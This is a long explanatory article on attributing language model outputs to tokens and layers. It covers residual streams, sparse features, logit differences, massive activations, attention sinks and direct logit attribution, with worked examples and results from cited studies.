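# Attributing language model outputs to tokens and layers with activation magnitudes and influence scores

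## What does it mean to attribute an output to tokens and layers?

In research on how language models work internally, attribution means dividing responsibility for an output among the parts of the computation that produced it. Given a piece of text, a language model scores every possible next word or word fragment. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, at every layer and every position in the text. An attribution method gives each activation, or group of activations, a number meant to measure how much the output depends on it.

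In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) mention three reasons researchers want such numbers: to audit whether a model behaves as its developers intended, to edit models reliably, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. They also call the problem open, because the methods that need little compute can miss activations that matter, and the reliable ones need too much compute to run on everything.

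### One prompt through a transformer

An example is the prompt "The capital of France is", which Eidt and Feldhus (2026) used in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* to demonstrate several analysis tools on the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. Like most current language models, OLMo-2 is a decoder-only transformer. Details differ between models, and those below follow the description of Meta's Llama family in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), since many other open models copied Llama's design.

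A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token, so the prompt has five positions. The model looks up each token in an embedding table and gets a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The length $d$ stays the same throughout the model. It is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

A stack of layers then updates the five vectors. Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block (often "MLP"), and each block adds its output to the vector that is already there:

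$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + F(\text{normalised input})_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $F$ is the block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. Because blocks only ever add, the vector at any depth is exactly the original embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds its negative.

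Attention moves information between positions, and nothing else in the model does. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the weights sum to one. It then adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies, and the weights determine from where. A mask sets the weights for later positions to zero. In the example, the model can use "France" to predict the word after "is" only if some head carries information from the fourth position to the fifth, directly or by way of earlier layers.

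The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically three or four times as long as the vector, and applies a nonlinear function to them to get the neuron activations. Llama-style models instead compute two such lists, apply the nonlinear function to one, and multiply the lists together element by element. A second matrix turns the activations back into a vector of length $d$. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

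The model normalises the vector before every block and once more at the end, rescaling $x$ to $\sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x \rVert$ so that its length is always the same. The contributions are therefore not fully separate, because a component that makes the vector longer shrinks every other component's share. Researchers commonly handle this by treating the scaling factor from the actual run as a constant.

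After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives the logits, one raw score per token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" gets the largest probability.

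### The grid of positions and layers

We can arrange all this in a grid, with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. The embeddings form the bottom row, layer zero. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers above that, so the five-token prompt fills 5 × 33 = 165 cells. The model takes its prediction from the top cell of the rightmost column.

Each cell in this grid can affect only cells in higher layers, at the same token or later ones. The top cells above "The", "capital", "of" and "France" cannot affect the word after "is", because there is no attention block above them to move information to a later token.

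The column labels can be misleading because, above layer zero, a cell in the "is" column also contains information that attention has mixed in from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream at one position often has space reserved for information about other tokens. A high score at layer 20 above "is" may therefore come entirely from "France".

The bottom row is the only one where each vector belongs to its own token. Scores for that row apply to the words of the prompt, so attribution to input tokens is the special case of layer zero. It is also the older and more familiar task. On the example prompt, Eidt and Feldhus found that "France" got the highest score of the five tokens, which is reassuring but doesn't show what the model did with it. The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* likewise explain that input attribution identifies what the model used, and that a user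 has to look at the layers above to find out how the model processed it.

Attribution to training data is a different problem, that of finding which training examples shaped the model. The direct test is removing an example, retraining the model and comparing the results. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that largely the same techniques are used for inputs, training data and internal components, namely perturbing something, taking a gradient or fitting a linear approximation. But training examples have no place in the grid, which describes a single run of a model with fixed weights.

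### What can sit in a cell

A cell can hold more than one kind of thing, and an attribution has to say which it is scoring.

| Unit | What it is | Size at one position and layer |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | Sum of the embedding and all block outputs so far | One vector of length $d$ |
| Attention head output | What one head adds to this position | One vector of length $d$ per head |
| Neuron | One entry of the feed-forward block's inner list | One number, with a fixed output vector |
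| Feature | One direction from a separately trained dictionary | One number, with a fixed output vector |

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend starting with the residual vector and moving to finer units after finding the region of interest. The whole vector is the easiest unit to locate, but it is the hardest to interpret because it mixes everything the model has stored at that position.

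Neurons look like the natural finer unit, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train, after the fact, to recover such directions. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set it out, it expands an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $a$ and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

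$$a = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of $a$ to zero. $a$ is typically 16 to 128 times as long as $x$. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is a feature, and the matching entry of $a$ is that feature's activation at this token. Ideally, a feature stands for something a person can name, such as "country-related terms", a label from Eidt and Feldhus's analysis of the France prompt. The reconstruction is never perfect, and what the features miss remains as an error term.

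A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vector it was given, while a transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. Both express the result as a sum of a few active features. In the original definition, from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), every feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features at one layer also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later feed-forward blocks.

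Researchers now disagree about whether learned features are better units than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many of their features essentially duplicate single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that closely match those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, such features make up between 6% and 37% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but between 58% and 83% of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs.

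They also replaced feed-forward blocks with only their most active neurons plus a small trained correction. The resulting model matched the original's predictions more closely than one built from transcoders, although it reproduced the activations less accurately. Transcoders were clearly better at detecting very specific concepts. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase also had that phrase in its strongest example 76% of the time, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Neurons are probably adequate for studying late layers, but probably not for finding a rare phrase.

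### Choosing a target

A language model outputs one logit for each token in its vocabulary, so "what caused this output?" has no definite answer until we choose a single number to explain, such as the logit or probability of "Paris".

The usual target for attribution is a logit difference, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their tokens' probabilities. Using it also makes the attribution contrastive, so that it explains why the model favors one token over another. Components that only raise the probability of city names in general increase both logits, and their effect cancels in the difference. If the target were "Paris" minus "the", their effect would remain, and the attribution would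 look quite different.

The other reason to use the logit difference rather than probability is that components' contributions to it add up. Blocks add vectors to the residual stream, and apart from normalisation the logit difference is a linear function of that stream, so a component that adds 1 to the difference adds 1 whatever the other components do. The effect of the same logit gain on a probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to the logit of "Paris", with the other logits unchanged, raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a gain of 9.22 logits but raises the probability by less than one percentage point.

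The choice of output measure can change which tokens and layers appear to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of feed-forward blocks at each token and layer while GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, recalled facts. The effects were concentrated on the last token of the subject's name when measured by probability, but much less so when measured by logit difference on the same prompts (in one version of the experiment, a ratio of 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference).

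Logit differences also have faults. A difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention can cause the latter just by damaging the model, and they suggest checking the two logits separately. Logit differences also have no upper limit, which Arora and colleagues raise as a problem for a standard benchmark. The benchmark keeps only a model's highest-scoring components, measures how much of the full model's logit difference remains, and averages the result over kept sets of different sizes. A value far above the full model's at some sizes can therefore hide a shortfall at others. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) argues for using probabilities alongside logits, because probabilities show how a token compares with the whole vocabulary and allow comparison between models whose logits have different scales.

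### Three questions about one unit

Given a unit and a target, we can ask three different questions. How active is the unit? How sensitive is the target to the unit, meaning how fast does the target change when the activation changes very slightly? And what happens to the target if the activation is actually set to another value? Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate families of methods, which they call magnitude analysis, gradient detection and causal attribution. People who informally call a unit "important" tend not to distinguish between them.

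An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the logit difference is $0.01A + 4B + \min(C, 2) + 3D$, where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are the activations of four units.

| Unit | Activation | Sensitivity | Change in logit difference if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A is by far the most active unit but has little effect on the output. C matters as much as B, but its sensitivity is zero because its effect has levelled off, so a slight change in its activation does nothing. D is inactive, so removing it has no effect, though switching it on would. Many influence scores multiply the first two columns to estimate effects without changing each activation in turn. This gives the right size of effect for A, B and D, but gives zero for C.

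The last column also depends on the replacement value. Setting an activation to zero is one form of ablation, and copying in its value from a run on a different prompt is activation patching. The two can produce different results for the same unit, so anyone making a claim about causal importance has to specify both the intervention and the target.

Real models show the same separation. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) studied ten language models on 15 tasks and built a direction for each concept from contrasting cases, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. They built some directions from activation values and others from gradients, which measure sensitivity. Directions from activation values were best at detecting whether a concept was present, while those from gradients were generally better at changing the model's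 behaviour through interventions. These results are about directions for whole concepts, and scores for single cells of the grid could in principle behave differently.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) supplies a likely reason. The researchers pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. At any one activation, the output was sensitive to movement along only a few directions. An activation vector can be long and still lie mostly along directions that the rest of the model barely responds to.

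## What does the size of an activation show?

Size is the easiest property of an activation to measure. One run of the model produces every activation in the grid, so a researcher can draw a heat map of their sizes without computing a gradient or changing anything. There are several ways to measure size, and they support different comparisons.

### Measures of size

The usual measure for a whole cell is the norm, or length, of its residual vector, $\lVert x \rVert = \sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$. This gives one number per token and layer, which suits a heat map and lets us compare tokens within a layer, but we can't tell from it what the vector contains.

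The simplest measure for a neuron or a feature is its activation $a$. It works well for comparing the same feature at different tokens. If a feature for country-related terms has the value 12 at "France" and 3 at "capital", it responded more strongly to "France". It is unsafe to compare the activations of two different features, because the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. For example, suppose a feature's activation is $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. Doubling the weights and halving the feature's output vector doubles the activation without changing what the feature adds.

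One remedy is to divide the activation by the largest value the feature reaches on a big collection of text. The result runs from 0 to 1 and shows how strong the activation is relative to that maximum. The maximum depends on the collection, and one extreme example can make every ordinary activation look weak.

The other remedy is to multiply the activation by the length of the vector the feature writes, giving $a\lVert w \rVert$. This is the length of what the feature adds, and the arbitrary scale cancels out. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, do the same for neurons, expressing a feed-forward block's output as a sum of unit-length vectors, each with its own coefficient. The lengths don't simply add up, because two features can write nearly opposite vectors.

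In this invented example, each measure ranks a different feature first:

| | Feature P | Feature Q | Feature R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Largest activation in the text collection | 40 | 12 | 1 |
| Activation relative to own maximum | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Length of output vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Length of what the feature adds | 2 | 6 | 1 |

### Why raw sizes change with depth

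None of the raw values allow a fair comparison between layers, because the residual vector usually gets longer as it passes through the model. When a block adds an update $u$ to the vector $x$, the new squared length is

$$\lVert x + u \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert u \rVert^2 + 2\,x \cdot u$$

If the update is at right angles to $x$, the last term is zero and the vector still gets longer. It gets shorter only if the update points far enough against $x$. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case, where $L$ independent updates of length one produce a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$. The vector grows faster when updates point the same way it does. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that such alignment is common early in training and can make the norm grow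 roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In GPT-2 XL, the norm increases by about 4.5% per layer over most of the model's depth, so it is almost five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5.

A bright cell near the top of a heat map may therefore reflect accumulation rather than anything the model did at that layer. An update of a given size also matters less there. The next block receives a normalised vector, so the update's effect depends on how far it turns the vector. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 2 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a vector of length 20 by only 3 degrees.

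Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, corrected for this by dividing the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the residual vector entering the layer. They studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

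We can compare this ratio across layers, but it is still only a measure of size. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers one at a time, the late layers turned out to matter about as much as the early ones for the prediction at the current position, despite their smaller ratios. The ratio also ignores direction. The researchers therefore measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual vector. It is positive when a layer strengthens what is already there, negative when it erases, and near zero when it writes something new. Much of the first half of the model mostly erased, and the second half mostly strengthened. (Their own caveat is that a layer which erases and writes at the same time will only show the erasing.)

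Norms can also differ greatly between tokens in the same layer. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a block cannot adjust for this, because normalisation removes the norm before the block receives the vector. The same block output can therefore change the vector substantially at one token and barely at another.

This matters most for the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compared the first token's norm with that of other tokens in 16 models and reported the largest ratio at any layer. The ratio was 310 in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 in Mistral-7B, but only about 3 to 6 in the Qwen3.5 models and 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B. A norm heat map of "The capital of France is" would probably look unremarkable in OLMo-2-7B, while in Llama-3.1-8B the first token's bright column would make everything else look dark.

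The bright column can also distort averages. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the residual vectors over all tokens of each text and measured how similar the averages were from layer to layer. They compared this similarity with the level expected if a model's layers wrote completely unrelated updates. Fifteen models showed more similarity than this reference, and Gemma-3-12b showed less. When the researchers divided each token's vector by its norm before averaging, all 16 models showed more similarity than the reference. Gemma-3-12b also exceeded it when they left out the first token.

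### Massive activations

Most of the first token's extra length comes from a few coordinates of its residual vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first systematic account of these values, which were up to 100,000 times larger than other coordinates. The paper's working definition of a massive activation is a value above 100 that is also at least about 1,000 times the median size in its layer.

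In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the four largest of about 40,000 activations had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. These large activations always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B, they appeared only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also appeared at other delimiters and at words like "and" and "of".

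The values hardly depended on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while values at the top 1% of sizes varied by several times their average.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model's performance depends on these values by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear and then running the remaining layers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

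| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity (WikiText) | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity (WikiText) | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four massive activations lowered LLaMA2-7B's score to roughly that of random guessing, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. But replacing the massive activations with their averages from other texts changed almost nothing.

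Both results make sense if massive activations work as constants. Later layers depend on them, but they are nearly the same for every prompt, so they can't explain why one prompt leads to "Paris" and another to "Rome". An attribution method would rank them among the most important activations in the model if it compared each activation with zero, but near the bottom if it compared each with its average. Both rankings would be correct, because the first measures how much the model depends on an activation and the second measures how much the activation's variation across prompts affects the output.

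Their locations fit this reading. The first token is the only one that all other positions can attend to, and periods and newlines carry little meaning, so a model loses little by overwriting it. This explanation comes from the 2024 paper and is plausible, but the interventions don't test it.

### How a spike forms and disappears

Two years later, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by a different group whose first author is also named Sun, traced the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. It calls the affected tokens spike tokens.

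A spike forms at the first token because that token can attend only to itself. An attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear map to its normalised vector whatever text follows. In the early layers, these maps turn the vector of almost any token toward one particular direction. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in first position. Periods and newlines end up near the same direction because early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

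One or two early feed-forward blocks then amplify the part of their input that lies along that direction. A Llama-style block multiplies two lists of numbers, both of which grow with the input, so the output grows with the square of the input. In Llama 2 7B, this amplification happens in the second of 32 layers.

The residual stream then carries the spike through the middle blocks, which typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31.

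All the blocks in between read the vector only after normalisation, which makes it nearly constant. Suppose that, of the four LLaMA2-7B values, 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the first token, and 802 and 477 to the period. The first pair is about three times as large as the second, but the ratio within each pair is almost the same, 1.69 and 1.68. Normalisation rescales each vector to length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. If we ignore the small coordinates, the first pair becomes 55.1 and 32.5, and the second becomes 55.0 and 32.7. At the first token, an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. The next block therefore receives nearly identical vectors for two tokens with different meanings and very different norms, and little of what was specific to each token remains.

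*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same stability in Qwen3-4B. The spike appeared in a single layer. From that layer through the middle layers, the first token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction, even for inputs from different tasks.

Mao and colleagues later corrected one part of the mechanism. The earlier analysis assumed that the block's nonlinear function leaves its input almost unchanged at spike tokens, but this was approximately true in only one of the six models they tested. They found a simpler trigger, a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2. They then fed the block random vectors. The output spiked when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they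 moved it to either of two other coordinates.

Judging by size here therefore understates the importance of the small value and overstates that of the large ones. A value near 9 determines whether values of about 400 appear one step later, but the larger values stand out on a heat map.

### When removing massive activations does little harm

Zeroing massive activations doesn't make every model collapse. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated the interventions on a much wider range of models. Zeroing raised perplexity on WikiText from 5.13 to 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B. Perplexity rose less in Falcon-7B, from 10.89 to 110, and barely changed in Phi-4 (6.08 to 6.23) and Gemma-3-12B (5.49 to 5.52). OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations under the 2024 definition.

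Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to tell when zeroing massive activations is harmful. The damage tended, though only weakly, to be greater where the spike rises abruptly, stays level and falls abruptly, but Gemma-7B was an exception. Replacing the values with their averages did almost no harm in nearly all cases. The better-supported finding is therefore that massive activations carry little information about the prompt. How much a model depends on them has to be measured for each model.

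### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention from many heads regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy. In LLaMA2-7B, the 2024 study found that attention concentrated on the spike tokens from layer 3 onward, right after the spikes appear. The heads copied nearly the same content from these tokens at every position. A weight of 0.9 on the first token can therefore mean that the head is adding little more than a constant. Attention weights also measure size, so maps of them need the same caution as maps of activation magnitudes.

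Researchers disagree about whether the spikes cause the sinks. The evidence that they do comes from interventions on trained models. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences in LLaMA-3.2-1B. When they set it low enough to remove the spike, the share of the next layer's attention going to the first token fell from 0.89 to 0.46. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger drop in Llama-3-8B, from 0.675 to 0.049, after holding the three massive coordinates at fixed values throughout the model.

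The same intervention left the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia intact, although it badly damaged all three models' predictions. The sample was only eight sequences, and fixing a coordinate at every token and layer is crude. Still, the difference between the models is too large to dismiss, and the paper attributes it to architecture, particularly the type of normalisation.

The case against comes mostly from training new models. In 2026 Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style 7B models, varying one design choice at a time. Their standard model had spikes of up to 3,818, and its sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are among the heads, was 46.0%. Adding an extra normalisation to each block's output cut the largest spike to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest spike to 153, while the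 sink ratio rose to 61.0%. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text.

When the researchers trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the spikes grew to 38,470 even as the sink ratio fell to 13.0%.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that attention sinks returned when researchers removed the vector that heads copy from the sink token, even though massive activations were still completely suppressed. It proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

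These results conflict less than they seem to. A model that had spikes throughout training may come to depend on them for its sinks, so that removing them after training breaks the sinks, while a model trained without spikes can learn to form sinks another way. Spikes are probably one way to form sinks, common in Llama-style models, but not a requirement.

### Reading a magnitude heat map

A few checks prevent most of the mistakes described above.

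1. Find out whether the prompt begins with a special start-of-text token, and draw the map both with and without the first column. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when that token was present.

2. Look for spikes in other columns, using the 2024 definition on individual coordinates. The type of word is not a safe guide. In some Gemma-3 models and in Falcon-7B, spikes also occurred at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold".

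3. Before comparing layers, divide each residual norm by the median norm of its layer. For the output of a block, divide by the norm of the residual vector at the same cell.

4. Don't expect normalisation to recover what is specific to the prompt at a spike token. Dividing the vector by its norm makes the column less bright, but the spike coordinates still make up nearly all of the vector. To see the others, remove the spike coordinates first and then normalise.

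5. Draw the same map for an unrelated prompt of the same length. Cells that are equally bright in both may well hold constants. Cells that differ are better candidates for a closer look, although a difference in size doesn't establish that the output depends on them.

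## How much does each layer and token write directly into the answer?

Direct logit attribution measures only the part of each block's output that lies along the direction separating "Paris" from "Rome". This shows whether the block directly raises or lowers the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome", which activation sizes can't show because they leave out direction. The method needs one run of the model and no gradients.

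### Splitting the logit difference

The residual vector at the final position is a sum, $x = e + \sum_l a_l + \sum_l m_l$, where $e$ is the embedding and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what the attention and feed-forward blocks of layer $l$ added there. Let $\rho$ be the normalisation factor, the root mean square of the coordinates of $x$. Let $w$ be the answer direction, which is the unembedding column for "Paris" minus the column for "Rome", with the final normalisation's learned weights multiplied in. Then

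$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{w \cdot x}{\rho} = \frac{w \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_l \frac{w \cdot a_l}{\rho} + \sum_l \frac{w \cdot m_l}{\rho}$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution. Because $\rho$ is the value from the actual run, the terms add up exactly to the model's logit difference.

We can split the attention terms further, by head and by source position. If $T$ is the final position and $x_j$ the normalised vector at position $j$, the direct contribution of position $j$ through one head is

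$$\frac{a_{Tj}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot w}{\rho}$$

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) use this finest level. On the France prompt, it would show how much of the preference for "Paris" each head copied from the "France" column. Feed-forward blocks can't be split this way because they receive only the vector at their own position.

All these terms describe writing into the rightmost column of the grid, which is the final position. A block that looks up a fact at the "France" position has no direct contribution, however much the answer depends on it. The head that later copies the result to the final position gets the credit instead.

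*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model. Each prompt had twelve sentences with made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The correct label led by 0.68 on average. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed +0.66, attention in layers 21–29 +0.14, and the late feed-forward blocks −0.11. The terms matched the model's output to within about 0.05, an error from low numerical precision.

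A layer's total can be small because large terms of opposite sign cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives an example with a prompt ending "The appropriate next action is to". The final layer's direct contribution was only +0.7. Within that total, features for verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but other features, including some for "assume" and related verbs, cancelled most of it.

### What the normalisation factor does

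An example with two dimensions and two layers shows right and wrong ways to read these numbers. The answer direction is (1, 0) and the embedding is zero.

| | Vector written | Length | Part along the answer direction | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.5, 20) | 20.0 | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Layer 2 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.14 |
| Sum | (2.5, 20) | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.18 |

The normalisation factor is $\sqrt{(2.5^2 + 20^2)/2} \approx 14.25$, and dividing the fourth column by it gives the last column. Layer 1 writes a vector ten times as long as layer 2's but contributes only a quarter as much, because nearly all of its vector points elsewhere.

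Removing layer 1 raises the logit difference from 0.18 to 1.41, although subtracting the layer's positive direct contribution would lower it to 0.14. The difference rises because the remaining vector, (2, 0), has a normalisation factor of 1.41, so layer 2's output counts ten times as much as before. A direct contribution is a share of the sum that the model actually computed, and it can have the wrong sign as a prediction of what removal would do.

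Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula for a component with no later blocks after it. If ablation changes the factor from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ and the component's direct contribution by $\Delta D$, the output changes by

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{\rho'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,\Delta D$$

In the example, the first term is +1.59 and the second is −0.35. The first term multiplies the whole existing logit, so a small change in the factor can matter. If the logit is 15, shrinking the factor by 2% adds about 0.3, which is more than many heads contribute.

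The same reversal happens in real models. Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation factor could change in response. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose even though the head's direct contribution had been positive. The effect on the factor also depended on the replacement value. On the 2% of tokens where another head in that layer had its highest direct contributions, zeroing that head always shrank the factor, while substituting its output from unrelated text shrank it on 91% of them.

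In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting errors for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit after subtracting the head's output from the final residual vector and recomputing the normalisation. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without normalisation, the gap was zero, as the algebra requires.

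That is a big error, but it is probably smaller for a logit difference than for a single logit, because the first term in the formula grows with the size of the target. The ranking of components may also be more accurate than the amounts. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared its direct contributions with interventions on the direct path alone and found the same pattern with different magnitudes.

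### Direct contributions and total effects

Even if normalisation were handled perfectly, a direct contribution would leave out all of a component's effects through later blocks. In Qwen3-4B, this leaves out most of the effect of the heads in layers 21–29 that Gao and Gao call readers, which collect the matching labels from earlier in the prompt. Switching to a matched prompt with the sentence classes flipped lowered the logit difference by 1.33, but direct attribution assigned only 0.36 of this drop to attention in layers 21–29.

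A separate intervention gave a different result on a similar set of prompts, where the flip lowered the logit difference by 1.80. Copying the outputs of just twenty readers from the flipped prompt into the original run lowered it by 1.08, but by only 0.39 when the inputs to later attention and feed-forward blocks were held fixed. About two thirds of the readers' effect therefore passed through later blocks, and direct attribution attributes that share to those blocks.

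Ablating a layer can also have a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both quantities for every block of a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on factual prompts. They expected ablation to have at least as large an effect as the direct contribution, since it also disrupts later blocks. For most prompts and layers the effect was smaller, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that made up for the loss. The two measures correlated well only in the late layers.

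We should test any forecast of an ablation's effect that is based on direct contributions. Gao and Gao tested one for the seven heads in layers 30–35 with the largest direct contributions. They predicted that removing these heads would cut the 0.68 lead by 0.3 to 0.5. The measured cut was 0.16, with a confidence interval from a cut of 0.56 to an increase of 0.24. They call this weak support, which seems fair.

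### The running total: logit lens and tuned lens

Instead of splitting the final sum into parts, we can look at how far it has got after each layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the residual vector $h_l$ after layer $l$ and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it straight away:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

*What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that the result is what the model would predict if no later layer added anything. The lens gives a full set of logits for each layer at the final position of the France prompt, so we can track how "Paris" rises or falls among them.

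The change in the lens value from one layer to the next differs from that layer's direct contribution because the lens recomputes the normalisation factor each time. If we swap the layers in the two-dimensional example so that (2, 0) comes first, the lens gives 1.41 after the first layer and 0.18 after the second. The second layer appears to remove most of the answer, but its direct contribution is still +0.035.

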